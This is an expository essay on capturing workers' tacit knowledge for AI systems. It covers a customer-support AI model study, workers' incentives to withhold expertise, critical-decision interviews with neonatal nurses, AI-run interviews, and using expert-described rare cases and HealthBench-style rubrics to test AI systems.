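Here *y* is the number of problems agent *i* solved per hour in month *t*. The term *δ* accounts for anything that affected all agents that month, such as tax season, and *α* accounts for lasting differences between agents. *X* is the agent's time in the job, *AI* is 1 if the agent had the assistant and 0 if not, and *ε* is the unexplained remainder. *β* is the effect of the assistant, if agents with and without it would otherwise have changed in the same way.

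When only the month and location are taken into account, agents with the assistant solved 24% more problems per hour. Also accounting for the individual agent and their experience reduces this to 15%, or 0.30 more problems an hour on a base of 1.97. Managers chose which agents got the assistant first, and those agents were already better than average, so part of the 24% reflects their skill. A small randomised pilot produced similar results, but the researchers had no data on its control group, so they used all the other agents without access for comparison.

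### Who gained

With the assistant, the least skilled fifth of agents solved 36% more problems per hour. The most skilled fifth showed no significant change in that rate, but they solved a slightly smaller share of problems and their customers were slightly less satisfied. New agents with the assistant did as well after two months as agents without it did after more than six.

The small decline among the best agents plausibly occurred because they already knew what the assistant had learned from people like them, and accepting an adequate suggestion takes less effort than writing a better reply. Across all agents, the solution rate and satisfaction scores hardly changed, so the extra speed did no obvious harm.

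Customers also wrote more politely and asked to speak to a manager about a quarter less often. This is an improvement if they were getting better answers, but asking for a manager is also a way to escalate a serious problem, and customers may be less likely to do it when a novice sounds like an expert. The researchers had no data on how many chats went to a manager.

### Evidence that skill moved from experts to novices

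The best evidence that agents learned from the AI's suggestions, rather than just pasting them in, comes from outages. When the system failed for minutes or hours, agents who were used to having it still finished chats 15% to 25% faster than before they first got it. Agents showed little improvement during an outage after one month of use, and more during one after three months. The improvement appeared only among agents who had followed the suggestions closely from the start, not among those who had mostly ignored them.

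One would expect this pattern if the agents had been learning. However, outages were rare, so the estimates are imprecise. They also cover only chat length, because the researchers did not know whether agents had solved the problem in a given chat.

The agents' language also changed. The researchers scored how similar two sets of messages were in meaning, where 1 means identical. The most and least skilled agents' messages scored 0.55 against each other without the assistant and 0.61 with it. That rise is larger than it looks, because even a skilled agent's own messages from before and after the assistant's introduction scored only 0.67. The less skilled agents' writing changed more, so they seem to have moved towards the experts. Some of the convergence may just be both groups accepting the same stock phrases, and the researchers call this evidence only suggestive.

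Among other things, the novices learned how Americans write. Agents in the Philippines often wished customers "a blessed day", which is correct English but unusual in the United States. Their messages became more like a native speaker's, and improved more than those of agents in America. In Collins's scheme this is collective tacit knowledge, and the assistant passed some of it on without making it explicit.

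### Common and rare problems

Half of all chats were about payroll and taxes or account access, and the assistant shortened these by about 10%. It shortened chats on moderately rare topics the most, by 14%. Chats on the rarest topics, which made up a tenth of the total, were 11% shorter.

Even a new agent knows how to reset a password, so the assistant's suggestions add little there. An agent may never have handled an order to deduct child support from an employee's wages, but the assistant was trained on chats by colleagues who had. Among topics that were equally common overall, it shortened chats by 15% for the agents who had handled the topic least and by 10% for those who had handled it most. Training an assistant this way has an advantage over leaving knowledge in people's heads, because it pools rare cases. If each of 5,000 agents sees an unusual problem once a year, the company has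 thousands of examples of it, far more than any one agent has.

The result is less informative about edge cases because the researchers sorted chats by topic. The rarest tenth of the study's 3 million chats still contains about 300,000, whereas an edge case might appear in only five, or in a chat about the most common topic. For example, a thief who has got into a customer's account might ask how to change the bank details for staff wages, which is a payroll question. The thief may be polite and in a hurry, and answering quickly would be the worst response because it would help them steal the wages. Such requests are too rare to affect the average for all payroll chats much, so that average would not reveal how the assistant handles them, just as a small test can miss a rare error.

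The assistant made no suggestion when data were scarce, a sensible precaution because it left the agent to think. But this works only if there is an agent, preferably one who has seen something similar. A novice who after two months performs like an agent with six months' experience has still seen only two months' worth of unusual cases.

### What the transcripts leave out

Suppose the thief's request reaches an experienced agent. She finds the hurry suspicious and asks how many people are on the payroll. The answer is wrong, so she says she must ring the number on file before making the change. The transcript contains her question and her refusal, but not that the hurry made her suspicious.

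A model trained on enough chats like this might learn to ask the same question without being told why. It has less to learn from when the agent's knowledge came from outside the chat. Managers at the company met each agent weekly and might pass on the fix for a new bug or explain a tax change. An agent who had heard about a fraud at one of these meetings would act on information that wasn't in any transcript, much as the NHS Direct nurses made decisions they never logged.

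If she has stopped a theft, the wages go to the right people and nothing further happens. Her chat looks bad by the usual measures because it took a long time, the request failed and the "customer" was annoyed. A model trained on labels for speed and resolution could learn not to do what she did. Giving extra weight to top performers might not help. The researchers ranked agents by speed, solution rate and customer satisfaction, and if the supplier picked its top performers in a similar way, a cautious agent might not have been among them.

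The labels also leave out most of what happens to the customer later. A customer who gets confident but wrong advice about payroll tax may give the agent a good score that afternoon and receive a penalty a year later. A company could link each chat to later events, such as complaints and reversed payments, as Sexton and colleagues linked helpline calls to hospital records. The company would still miss customers who never find out what went wrong or who leave without complaining.

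New problems are harder to handle because they don't appear in old transcripts, so the model depends on fresh chats in which a skilled person has worked out an answer. Over five months, the best agents came to follow the model's suggestions as often as everyone else, even though the quality of their work fell slightly. Their chats also went into later training, so the model was increasingly learning from its own suggestions. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that this could make future versions worse at new problems.

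The researchers found no such decline during the study. Agents who received a later version of the assistant gained as much in their first month as those who received an earlier one. But the product and the questions about it were fairly stable, and the experts were still working there. If software had replaced them, there would have been no expert chats about a new bug until somebody else solved it. One manager told the researchers that some contact centres already had skilled workers review the AI's suggestions and write better ones, which maintains the supply of expert answers with fewer people.

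The study also cannot show how well the assistant would have done alone. Agents followed only 38% of its suggestions on average. Many of the others may have been harmless but unnecessary, and some were presumably wrong. The 15% gain therefore came from agents using the software while free to reject its advice. A current model would probably make much better suggestions than one based on GPT-3, and its general training would already cover payroll fraud. It still could not be trained on what an agent heard in an unrecorded meeting.

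### Who supplied the skill

The best agents provided the chats that counted most in training but gained the least from the assistant. Managers estimated that bonuses made up 20% to 40% of an agent's pay. Because the bonuses depended on targets such as chats per hour and problems solved, the assistant probably raised the pay of many novices, but an expert whose solution rate slipped could lose money. The managers warned that companies commonly raise targets when too many people meet them.

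Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that the company could have handled the same number of problems with 12% fewer hours of work. They did not observe whether the company cut jobs.

Companies have long wanted to capture what their workers know. Early in the 20th century, the engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor sent managers onto American factory floors with stopwatches and notebooks to record it, according to The Straits Times' *Why would you agree to train an AI that replaces you?* (2026). A chat system records this knowledge automatically, so workers may not notice that they are passing it on.

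### When it pays to withhold knowledge

A worker who does notice has a choice to make. Looking only at her own interests, she does better to withhold what she knows if

$$\Delta p \times L > b + k$$

where *Δp* is how much sharing raises her chance of losing the job, *L* is what losing it would cost her, *b* is what she gets for sharing, and *k* is what withholding would cost her, such as a lost bonus or trouble with her manager.

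Suppose losing her job would cost a support agent eight months' pay, counting time out of work and lower wages afterwards. If sharing raises her risk of losing the job by ten percentage points, it costs her 0.8 months' pay on average. A bonus of a full month's pay would be enough to cover this, but half a month's pay would be too little unless withholding would also cost her at least 0.3 months' pay.

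The calculation changes if the company can learn the same thing from many people. Suppose it takes the chats of 5,000 agents to raise everyone's risk by ten points, with each agent contributing equally. One agent's chats then raise her own risk by 0.002 points, which costs her about a minute and a half of pay, so it makes sense for her to share them for the price of a coffee. But if all 5,000 agents do the same, each one's risk rises by the full ten points.

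A support agent who alone knows how to handle a certain problem is in a stronger position, because the company cannot get the answer from a colleague. So the knowledge most worth withholding may be the hardest to replace, including how to handle some edge cases. But withholding it protects her only if her employer realises that it needs her. A manager who has never heard of the problem will cut her job anyway, and the company will lose the knowledge too. She would do better to tell the manager that the problem exists and keep the solution to herself.

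Support agents can't easily hold back what they know in a recorded chat without serving the customer badly and losing a bonus. *Training Your Replacement* (Gans and Landry, 2026) describes subtler ways to do it, such as leaving out context when diagnosing a problem, not labelling exceptions, and dealing with customers on channels that nobody records. None of these has to slow the worker down, and an unlabelled exception may be exactly the case a system needs to learn from.

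### Whether workers do withhold it

In April 2026 Meta installed software on employees' computers that recorded their keystrokes, mouse movements and screens to train AI. It was cutting about a tenth of its workforce at the time, and many employees thought the data would help replace them. More than 1,600 signed a petition asking Meta to cancel the programme or make it optional, and by June the company had scaled it back, according to Gans and Landry.

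Workers who quietly withhold knowledge are harder to observe than those who protest openly. Michelle (2026), in *Employees Conceal Their Expertise To Ward Off AI Replacement*, reports that workers are hiding expertise even from colleagues because they fear companies will use it to train AI. If this is common, it harms novices as well as the AI system, because novices also learn from colleagues. In a survey described in Fortune's *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI* (2026), 45% gave fear of becoming replaceable as their reason for holding back from using AI, rather than from sharing knowledge with it.

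A survey experiment by Cullen, Li and Li gives firmer evidence. It offered people a $10 bonus for permission to use answers they had already given. Half of the 971 participants first watched a video explaining that such data can train AI systems, while the rest watched a similar video without that explanation. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI* reports that 41% of the first group turned down the money, compared with 25% of the second. However, the experiment involved survey answers rather than years of expertise, and most people took the $10 even after watching the video about AI training.

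Song and colleagues used a simulated task that was closer to actual work. Thirty of the 31 participants who were told that human professionals would reuse their material agreed, compared with 23 of the 30 who were told that AI systems would. They gave broadly similar answers when the researchers asked to put the material in a real repository. The groups were small, so the size of the gap is very uncertain, though chance is unlikely to explain all of it.

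People assigned to AI expected more strongly to lose influence as experts, rating this 4.1 out of 7, compared with 3.1 in the other group. Five of them mentioned being replaced, as did one person in the other group. One participant said they liked giving advice to coworkers and trainees but were hesitant to share it with AI tools.

The support assistant was trained on conversations, and the participants' reluctance to release this kind of material had less to do with AI. Among those who agreed to share anything, 65% released their conversations to AI and 63% to people. They worried about private details and about remarks being taken out of context. A company might therefore get more conversations from its staff by removing names and personal information, even if it doesn't address their fear of being replaced.

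The participants in Song and colleagues' study could refuse to share, but support agents whose employer records every chat may not have that choice. Song and colleagues think participants may have been more willing to share in a paid study than they would be at work. The study also did not test whether the most expert participants were the ones who refused, which would matter more for safety than the average willingness to share.

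### Credit, consent, pay and job guarantees

Credit is the cheapest way to encourage sharing, and it raises *b* in the calculation. Participants in the AI group rated its effect on their willingness to share at 6.1 out of 7, where 4 meant no change, compared with 5.0 in the human group. Of all the conditions Song and colleagues proposed, credit showed the clearest difference between the groups. But not everyone wants their name on their work. One participant feared that publicising workplace situations would cause "a lot of internal drama".

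*Creating AI Coworkers* (Cullen and Perez-Truglia, 2026) is the registered plan for a trial of whether credit changes what people do. About 5,000 employees of a consulting firm can each create an AI "coworker" trained on their own knowledge. Employees in half of the roughly 300 teams are offered recognition, chances of promotion, and intellectual property that they can take with them if they leave. The intellectual property could also reduce *L*, because it would be worth something to the next employer. The trial runs until July 2027. Its main measure is how many people sign up, but someone could sign up for the credit and still leave out the exceptions that make her hard to replace.

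Consent gives workers a say over who uses their knowledge and for what. People in the AI group also valued continuing control, the ability to correct, restrict or withdraw what they had shared (6.0, compared with 5.3 in the human group). One wanted to be notified whenever the system used their contribution, so they could correct outdated information. Such notifications may improve safety more than a right to withdraw, because a worker who knows the exceptions can see where the system misapplies her advice. Withdrawal is also hard to carry out because, as Ekelhart and colleagues point out, expertise can persist in a company's systems even if nobody has trained a model on it.

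Paying agents raises *b* more directly. In Gans and Landry's model, a worker earns more than she could elsewhere, but her job ends once she has trained the AI system. The threat of dismissal normally discourages slacking, but it is weaker if she will lose the job anyway. A company that pays only wages therefore has to raise them, and may train its AI more slowly as a result. The remedy is a completion bonus equal to what the job would have been worth to her without AI. In the earlier example, the bonus would be eight months' pay, and the agent would have to trust the company to pay it.

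Paying workers a bonus when the system's training is complete solves their problem and the company's, but it could make the safety problem worse. Somebody has to decide when training is complete, probably by testing the system on common cases. A worker who gets eight months' pay when the system passes has little reason to mention a danger that the tests left out. It might be better to hold back part of the bonus and pay it for reports of useful exceptions that the system had failed on, with someone else checking the reports so that nobody gains by inventing them.

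Cullen and colleagues argue that workers should bargain collectively over payment for their data, so that nobody can undercut the rest. Each individual sale makes the other workers' knowledge less valuable to the company, as with the 5,000 agents who each shared their chats for almost nothing. Most workers in Cullen and colleagues' survey, however, preferred to own and sell their data individually.

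A job guarantee reduces *Δp* instead of paying people to accept it. When asked what mattered most, eight of the 30 people in the AI group mentioned job protection or protection against unfair evaluation. It is hard to get agents to believe such a promise, especially if they have heard what happened to Kathryn Sullivan at the Commonwealth Bank. A guarantee also reduces the savings that made automation attractive.

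Keeping experts employed has a safety advantage that the other remedies lack, because they are still there when a new problem appears. The software company could have guaranteed its best agents' jobs and given them the chats for which the assistant had no suggestion. Their answers would have become training data for the next version, and the company could still have saved some of the 12% of hours by hiring fewer novices. But fewer novices would then have grown into experts, so in ten years the company would need to find experts elsewhere.

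## Interviewing nurses to record warning signs they could not explain

A support agent's typing records at least some of the agent's judgement. But a nurse who thinks a baby looks wrong may type nothing until she has called the doctor, so software trained on the hospital's records would not learn what first worried her. Asking her may not help, because she may not know either. Around 1990, researchers working with nurses in neonatal intensive care, which treats premature and very sick newborns, used a way of questioning them that revealed much more than a plain question did. Structured methods for getting experts to reveal what they notice and do are called knowledge elicitation.

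### What the nurses had noticed

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes how some experienced neonatal nurses could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses could not explain how they knew, and put it down to intuition.

In a study published in 1993, Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter interviewed 17 nurses who had worked in neonatal intensive care for an average of eight years. They asked each nurse to recall particular babies she had looked after, rather than asking for her general views on infection. The interviews produced 70 warning signs, 25 of which did not appear in the medical and nursing literature of the time.

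A few cues were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. In *Sources of Power* (1998), Klein gives the example that adults with an infection tend to become more irritable, while premature babies become less so. If a baby had cried every time someone lifted it onto the scales, and one day it didn't, an experienced nurse would worry. Software probably couldn't have found this cue in a chart, because nurses don't normally record that a baby didn't cry. The silence is also meaningful only to someone who knows that this baby usually cries.

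Crandall and another colleague, Gamblian, took the findings to nurses at a second hospital, who confirmed them. This makes it unlikely that the cues were beliefs particular to one ward, though agreement among nurses is weaker evidence than a count of how many quiet babies turned out to be infected. Crandall and Gamblian then turned the cues into a training programme for new neonatal nurses, which Kahneman and Klein say spread widely through the profession.

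### The interview, step by step

The researchers used the critical decision method, which Klein, Calderwood and MacGregor set out in a 1989 paper. Klein's company had developed it to learn how fire commanders make good decisions in seconds. *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making* (Klein and MacGregor, 1988) includes the interview guide used with fire officers. Most of the questions below are adapted from that guide for use with nurses.

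1. Choose a real incident. It should be recent and difficult, and one in which a less experienced person might have failed. "Tell me about a baby you were worried about before anyone else was."
2. Build the timeline. The nurse first tells the whole story with as few interruptions as possible. The interviewer then goes back over it and notes what happened when, and what she knew at each point. "When did you last think she was fine?"
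3. Find the decision points. These are the moments when the nurse could have done something else. The interviewer also marks each moment when her view of the baby changed. "You could have waited for the next check. Why didn't you?"
4. Probe each point for cues and goals. "What did you see, hear or feel when you picked her up?" "What were you hoping to rule out?" "Did she remind you of an earlier baby?" "What did you want to know that you couldn't find out?"
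5. Ask what a novice would have missed. "What would someone in her first month on the ward have done at this point? Where would she have gone wrong?"

The interviewer asks nurses what they remember rather than why they were worried. A nurse who can only explain her worry by saying "I just knew" may still remember that the baby's arm felt limp when she changed the nappy. The interviewer also asks about novices because an expert may no longer notice that she checks a baby's colour, but she has probably seen a trainee forget to do it.

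Even so, cues were particularly hard to get. Klein and MacGregor found that the faster experts had recognised a situation, the less able they were to report the cues they had used. The researchers had more success when the experts had had time to think.

The interviewees mostly enjoyed it. Some people who were not on the list volunteered because they wanted their expertise recorded. But most of that work was for training people or research, and a nurse who expects the result to replace her has good reason to be less forthcoming.

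### How much experts leave out when nobody probes

An organisation can't save time by skipping these interviews and asking its best people to write down what they do. Some of the best evidence for this comes from surgeons. In a 2014 paper in *Academic Medicine*, Maura Sullivan and colleagues at the University of Southern California described filming three expert surgeons as they taught an emergency operation in which the surgeon cuts an airway through the front of the neck. The researchers compared the lessons with a list of 46 steps that they had compiled by interviewing the same three surgeons and three others.

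| Type of step | Number on the list | Average share the teachers left out |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical knowledge | 14 | 71% |
| Actions | 27 | 51% |
| Decisions | 5 | 73% |

The surgeons were trying to teach and presumably did not want to hide anything. They left out a larger share of the decisions than of any other part of the procedure, and a developer would need the decisions most. In the later interviews, they described 44% of the steps without prompting and 66% with it.

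These figures come from only three teachers. The list also pooled the knowledge of six people, so a surgeon could "omit" a step that he never performs. Still, the gain from prompting compares each surgeon with himself, so it doesn't depend much on whether the list was perfect. A third of the steps were still missing after prompting, so a specification based on an interview with one expert is likely to miss some too.

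The neonatal nurses showed the same pattern. Before the probing, they left cues out or described them only in vague clusters.

### Turning one sign into a rule

A similar study of another disease, necrotising enterocolitis, shows what a developer would get from such interviews. This infection kills part of a baby's bowel, and in the early 1990s it killed 20% to 40% of the babies who developed it. In *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills*, Militello (1995) used the critical decision method to interview 19 nurses from three hospitals.

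Nursing textbooks already listed the signs of the disease, but they often mixed early signs with late ones and did little to help a nurse who had seen one of them. This is a serious shortcoming on a neonatal ward, because most babies show each of the early signs at some point. A swollen belly, for example, may just mean that the baby's gut is immature.

When something looked abnormal, the nurses searched the chart for a harmless explanation. They also knew which signs should appear next if the disease was really developing. Militello sorted the signs they described into three groups: early trouble in the bowel, such as a swelling belly or undigested milk in the stomach; general signs of infection, such as a change of colour or more pauses in breathing; and late signs, such as a hard belly or visible blood in the stool.

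Suppose a developer wants to turn one of the early signs, a growing belly, into a rule for monitoring software. The table follows the nurses' strategy, but the six hours, the two centimetres and the recent feed are invented.

| Part of the rule | What the specification contains | What gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Cue | The baby's belly is larger than before | The nurse compares the baby with how it has looked all week, not just with the last number |
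| Observation | Measure with a tape every six hours and flag a rise of 2 cm | Two centimetres means more on a smaller baby, and the skin may look tight before the tape shows anything |
| Exceptions | Ignore a rise that the chart explains, such as a recent feed | The nurse judges whether the explanation is good enough, and can think of ones that aren't on the list |
| Action | Check for other bowel signs and for signs of infection | One of the signs of infection is "look of the baby" |
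| Escalation | Tell a doctor or the nurse in charge if there are two early bowel signs with signs of infection; call a doctor at once for any late sign | Nurses did the first of these only "in most cases", and the rule doesn't record what was different about the rest |

The "look of the baby" is the most awkward entry. After up to two hours of probing per nurse and careful analysis of the transcripts, part of the answer was still that the baby looked wrong. No chart has a field for this, and it would be better to add one than to delete the entry, as a developer who wants a complete rule will be tempted to do. The software could prompt the nurse to record whether the baby looks right to her and count a "no" as a sign of infection. The rule could then use her judgment without her having to explain it, but only while there is a nurse at the cot.

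A nurse should also be able to escalate a concern without naming a disease. In *Nurses' Problem Detection of Infection Risk*, Gregg (2015) gave nurses written cases of patients who might be developing infections in hospital. Gregg found that noticing something was wrong and working out what it was could happen together, but were distinct processes. Time pressure seemed to make nurses worse at noticing problems. The meningitis call in 2024 went wrong partly because the handler had to choose a main symptom before the program would continue. A rule that requires a suspected diagnosis could similarly delay a worried nurse.

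The escalation part of the rule also rests on the least reliable part of the data. Two people independently classified a sample of the transcripts, and Militello measured their agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.81 for the cues a nurse had noticed but only 0.50 for what she had done about them.

### What a rule gains

A written rule can also be more accurate than the person it came from. Kahneman and Klein describe a 1970 study by Goldberg, in which 29 clinicians judged from personality-test scores whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg worked out how much weight each clinician gave to each of 11 scales, and built a simple formula that applied those weights the same way every time. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were based on. People are inconsistent, and can give different answers to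 the same case on different days.

A tired nurse at the end of a night shift might well miss a swollen belly that a rule would flag. But the clinicians in Goldberg's study received all their information as numbers on a page, so the formula had the same information they did. On a neonatal ward, somebody has to notice a limp arm before a formula can give it a weight. A rule may weigh recorded signs more consistently than a nurse does, but it can't use signs that nobody has recorded.

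Interviews sometimes show that experts' knowledge should not be turned into rules. Klein and MacGregor gave a sponsor short case studies of how its data analysts worked. The sponsor had been considering an expert system, software that applies rules taken from experts, but dropped the project once it understood the work better. More often, interviews are used to improve a system's design. Baxter, in *Using cognitive task analysis to facilitate the integration of decision support systems*, describes interviews by the same method on a neonatal ward during the development of FLORENCE, an expert system for setting ventilators. They were meant to find out what in the ward's way of working might make staff reject the system.

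### Reasons invented afterwards

The best-known objection to interviewing experts is that people are bad at knowing why they did something. In an experiment that the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson reported in 1977, shoppers chose between four identical pairs of stockings. They strongly favoured the pair on the right, but none mentioned its position when asked for their reasons.

Kahneman and Klein accept that researchers can't expect experts to explain their decisions accurately, and have to infer the reasons from what experts remember seeing and doing. This is an improvement, but what a nurse remembers may also be inaccurate. By the time of the interview, she knows that the baby was infected, has probably told the story several times, and may now remember signs that she read about in the notes the next day. Interviewers can check parts of her account against the chart, which was written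 before the outcome was known, but they can't use it to check the unrecorded cues that the interview is meant to collect.

Experts can also be confidently wrong. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt sure he could tell who would do well, even after the results showed that the assessments had almost no value. He and Klein eventually agreed that an expert's intuition should be trusted only if the situation contains regular patterns and the expert has had a chance to learn them.

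Interviewers have more reason to trust neonatal nurses' hunches about infection, because infections follow rough patterns and a nurse who suspects one soon gets a test result. A volunteer on an eating-disorder helpline, however, rarely finds out what happened to the caller, and a child-protection screener who rejects a report may never hear of the family again. Their hunches may still be good, but an interviewer has less reason to assume so and should look harder for outcomes to check them against.

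### Memorable babies and ordinary ones

The method deliberately seeks out unusual incidents in which experience made a difference. These are vivid and easier to recall, and they suit a developer looking for edge cases. But a nurse may spend a whole interview on the ward's most dramatic case of the year and never mention the 50 babies whose slightly swollen bellies she correctly ignored. A system built to a specification based on such interviews would probably raise too many alarms.

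The trouble is easy to see with some arithmetic. Suppose that 5% of the babies on a ward develop the bowel disease, and that each early sign appears in 80% of those babies and 20% of the others. If the signs are otherwise unrelated, the chance that a baby with *n* of them has the disease is

$$P_n = \frac{0.05 \times 0.8^n}{0.05 \times 0.8^n + 0.95 \times 0.2^n}$$

This comes to 17% for one sign, 46% for two and 77% for three. A nurse who called a doctor on the basis of one sign alone would be wrong about five times out of six, even though each sign is valid. Some cues are therefore useful only in combination, and a flat list of cues is a poor specification even if every item is correct.

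In practice the signs are related. A slow gut could cause both a swollen belly and undigested milk, so the second sign adds less evidence than the formula assumes. This may be why the nurses wanted signs of infection as well as two bowel signs before they called a doctor. A harmless bowel problem would be less likely to change the baby's colour than to cause a second bowel sign.

Interviews can reveal which combinations worry nurses, but they can't supply the 80% or the 20%. Militello asked for incidents in which a nurse had wrongly suspected the disease and ones in which she had missed it, a good precaution that more interviewers should copy. But the published counts show how often nurses mentioned each sign at different levels of concern, not how often the baby turned out to be ill. To get those figures, a hospital would have to record the signs in every baby, including the healthy ones,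 for some months.

Militello also compared 14 highly experienced nurses with five who had only one to three years in neonatal care, and was surprised to find few differences in how they assessed babies. Five nurses are too few to prove much, but if the result is right, two years on the ward may be enough to learn these strategies. A hospital that loses its veterans could then recover this skill fairly quickly, provided its nurses still look after babies.

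### The hours it takes

The 19 interviews lasted between an hour and a half and two hours each, and took about 28 to 38 hours of nurses' time in total. Someone then had to transcribe the recordings, divide the incidents into 117 changes of assessment, and classify what the nurse noticed and did at each one. The interviews and analysis produced guidance on one disease. The experts with the most to say are usually the busiest, and Klein and MacGregor note that some very good ones dislike talking about their work.

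Researchers have tried to make the method easier to use. Militello (2026) reviews more than 30 years of such studies and describes a simplified set of techniques from 1998 for people with no background in cognitive psychology. The review also describes a project that used interviews to develop training in recognising sepsis. Even with simpler techniques, interviewers still need to know when to ask a follow-up question after a nurse says "I just knew".

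### Interviews by AI

A language model can interview every nurse on a ward at once, at any hour, and ask follow-up questions. In *Conversations at Scale*, first released in 2024, Friedrich Geiecke and Xavier Jaravel had a model interview members of the public by text about topics such as their political views and what gives their lives meaning. Sociologists rated the interviews about as good as those an average human expert would conduct under the same conditions.

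The study is encouraging about cost, but it asked people about their political views, which they already know or can at least produce on request. It does not show whether a model could help a nurse remember a detail such as a baby's limp arm. A text interview also loses some cues a human interviewer would use, such as a pause or a hand movement showing how the baby was lying.

A 2025 paper by Gianlucca Zuin and colleagues, *Leveraging LLMs for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts*, is closer to the problem. Their AI agent questions employees one after another, working out whom to ask next, until it can describe a company's datasets. In 864 trials, it recovered 94.9% of the knowledge. But the companies and their employees were simulated, and what each employee knew was already in words. The agent had to find the right person, which is useful for knowledge that nobody has thought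 to pass on, but it did not have to help anyone put what they knew into words for the first time.

Yuan (2026), in *Tacit Signal Infrastructure*, suggests following experts over time instead of interviewing them once. An AI system would collect their early suspicions, and the experts would later judge whether its interpretations made sense. This would avoid much of the problem with hindsight, because a nurse would record her worry before she knew how the baby did. The proposal has no results yet.

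### Measuring what words leave out

Another line of work tries to measure how much of a judgement people can put into words. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected 317 million real judgements of 2.8 million texts, such as which papers won prizes and which jokes got votes. For each of 42 tasks, they compared three ways of predicting the judgement. The first used only checks that a program can run, such as whether code passes its tests. The second added criteria written in ordinary language, and the third was a model trained directly on the texts and judgements. If the third predicts better than the second, the difference measures what the written criteria miss.

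In every field, written criteria and programs together missed some of what was predictable. They captured at least 85% of it in coding, mathematics, journalism and law, but between 61% and 85% in a group that included fiction and academic peer review. The share they missed tended to be larger where more people took part in the judgement, which fits Collins's view that communities hold knowledge their members can't spell out. Spangher and colleagues also found that the more weight a model gave to stated criteria, the more of the unstated preference it lost.

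The comparison with nurses is imperfect. Language models generated the criteria from examples, so a good interviewer might have put into words what the models missed. The trained model could also read everything the judges were assessing, whereas a model trained on hospital charts could not learn from a baby's colour unless somebody had recorded it.

Their way of estimating what they had missed would be useful on a ward, however. They searched for criteria in rounds. If *μ* is the share of the last round's proposals that nobody had made before, and *G* is how much that round improved the predictions, then the value still to be found is at most about

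$$G \times \frac{\mu}{1-\mu} + s \times v$$

The second term allows for *s* rare criteria, each worth up to *v*. Suppose the last few nurses interviewed mention 60 cues, of which six are new, and adding those six lets the hospital catch another two in every 100 infections. Then *μ* is 0.1, and the first term suggests that further interviews would let the hospital catch only about 0.2 more in every 100. From the first term alone, a manager could reasonably stop interviewing.

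The first term is based on the assumption that people mention the most valuable cues first. The allowance covers valuable cues that come up later, such as a sign that one nurse has seen only twice in 20 years but that would save a baby's life. An AI interviewer that costs almost nothing per conversation could keep interviewing nurses long after a manager would have stopped paying for human interviewers. If a nurse kept saying that the baby just looked wrong, the AI could refer that nurse to a human interviewer.

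## Turning workers' knowledge into tests for AI systems

A developer who has interviewed nurses or call handlers can add what they said to a system's instructions. The incidents these workers describe are also useful as tests, because a system can have the right instruction and still fail to follow it. Workers can help most with dangers so rare that a random sample of past cases would probably miss them.

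### Why random tests miss rare dangers

Suppose a dangerous situation comes up once in every 50,000 contacts with a helpline. The chance that *n* random contacts include it at least once is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{50{,}000}\right)^{n}$$

A situation that arises on average once in 50,000 contacts has about a 4% chance of appearing in a test set of 2,000 contacts. A worker who has handled 50,000 contacts, which takes four or five years at 50 a day, has about a 63% chance of having met it. Among ten such workers, at least one has almost certainly met it.

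These figures are upper limits on what workers can report. A worker may not have recognised the danger, especially if she never heard what happened to the caller. Even if she did, she may not think of it when someone asks her years later. Suppose workers recognise the situation half the time, and mention one in five of the cases they recognised. The chance that the ten workers supply the case then falls to about 63%. That is still 16 times the chance of finding it in the random test set. (The workers also have to have been there. If the situation arises only at night, ten day staff may never have met it.)

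A perfect result on random tests is also weaker evidence than it looks. Under the statistical "rule of three", if a system has no failures in *n* random tests, one can be 95% confident that its failure rate *p* is below about 3/*n*, the approximate solution of (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. With 2,000 tests the limit is 0.15%, so a helpline with a million contacts a year could still have up to 1,500 failures a year. A system that always failed in the one-in-50,000 situation would have a 96% chance of never encountering it in those tests.

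Suppose that workers describe the situation and the developer writes 30 realistic versions of it. If the system handles all 30, then by the same rule its failure rate in that situation is below about 10%. Since the situation occurs once in 50,000 contacts, such failures should affect fewer than one contact in 500,000. Establishing the same thing would take 1.5 million random tests. But the 30 tests cover only this one danger, and they cover it only if they resemble real calls.

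To estimate the overall failure rate *F*, the developer can add up the results for each type of case:

$$F = \sum_k w_k f_k$$

Here *f* is the system's failure rate on the chosen cases of type *k*, and *w* is the share of real contacts of that type. If some failures are much worse than others, each term can also include a weight for the harm done.

Testing gives the failure rates, but the share of contacts that involve each danger is harder to estimate. Estimates based on workers' memories will probably be too low, because workers forget some cases and overlook others. Estimates from software that searches the records may be far too high. If a danger occurs in one contact in 50,000 and the software wrongly flags one harmless contact in 1,000, it will flag about 50 harmless contacts for every real case.

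The tests also need harmless cases that look dangerous. If 500 of these occur for every real danger, a system that raises the alarm on 2% of them will produce ten false alarms for each real danger, and staff may stop taking its alarms seriously.

### How HealthBench scores an answer

The best-known set of tests based on experts' criteria is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025. It contains 5,000 health conversations in which the user is a member of the public or a clinician. OpenAI worked on it with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. The physicians wrote the rubrics. The conversations came partly from software and partly from people trying to make models fail, and OpenAI selected difficult ones.

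There are 48,562 different criteria, about ten for each conversation. Each is worth between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for things a good answer should avoid. The score is the number of points earned divided by the maximum possible:

$$S = \frac{\text{points for all criteria met}}{\text{sum of the positive points}}$$

For example, suppose a user writes that her father has taken too many blood pressure tablets. This rubric is invented:

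- Tells her to get emergency help now: +10
- Asks which tablets and how many: +7
- Explains which symptoms to watch for: +5
- Uses plain language: +3
- Suggests waiting until morning: −8

An answer that did everything right except tell her to get emergency help would score 15 out of 25, or 60%, which is about what the best models average on HealthBench. A model could average 60% by leaving out minor details or by sometimes leaving out the most important advice, and only the results for individual criteria can show which.

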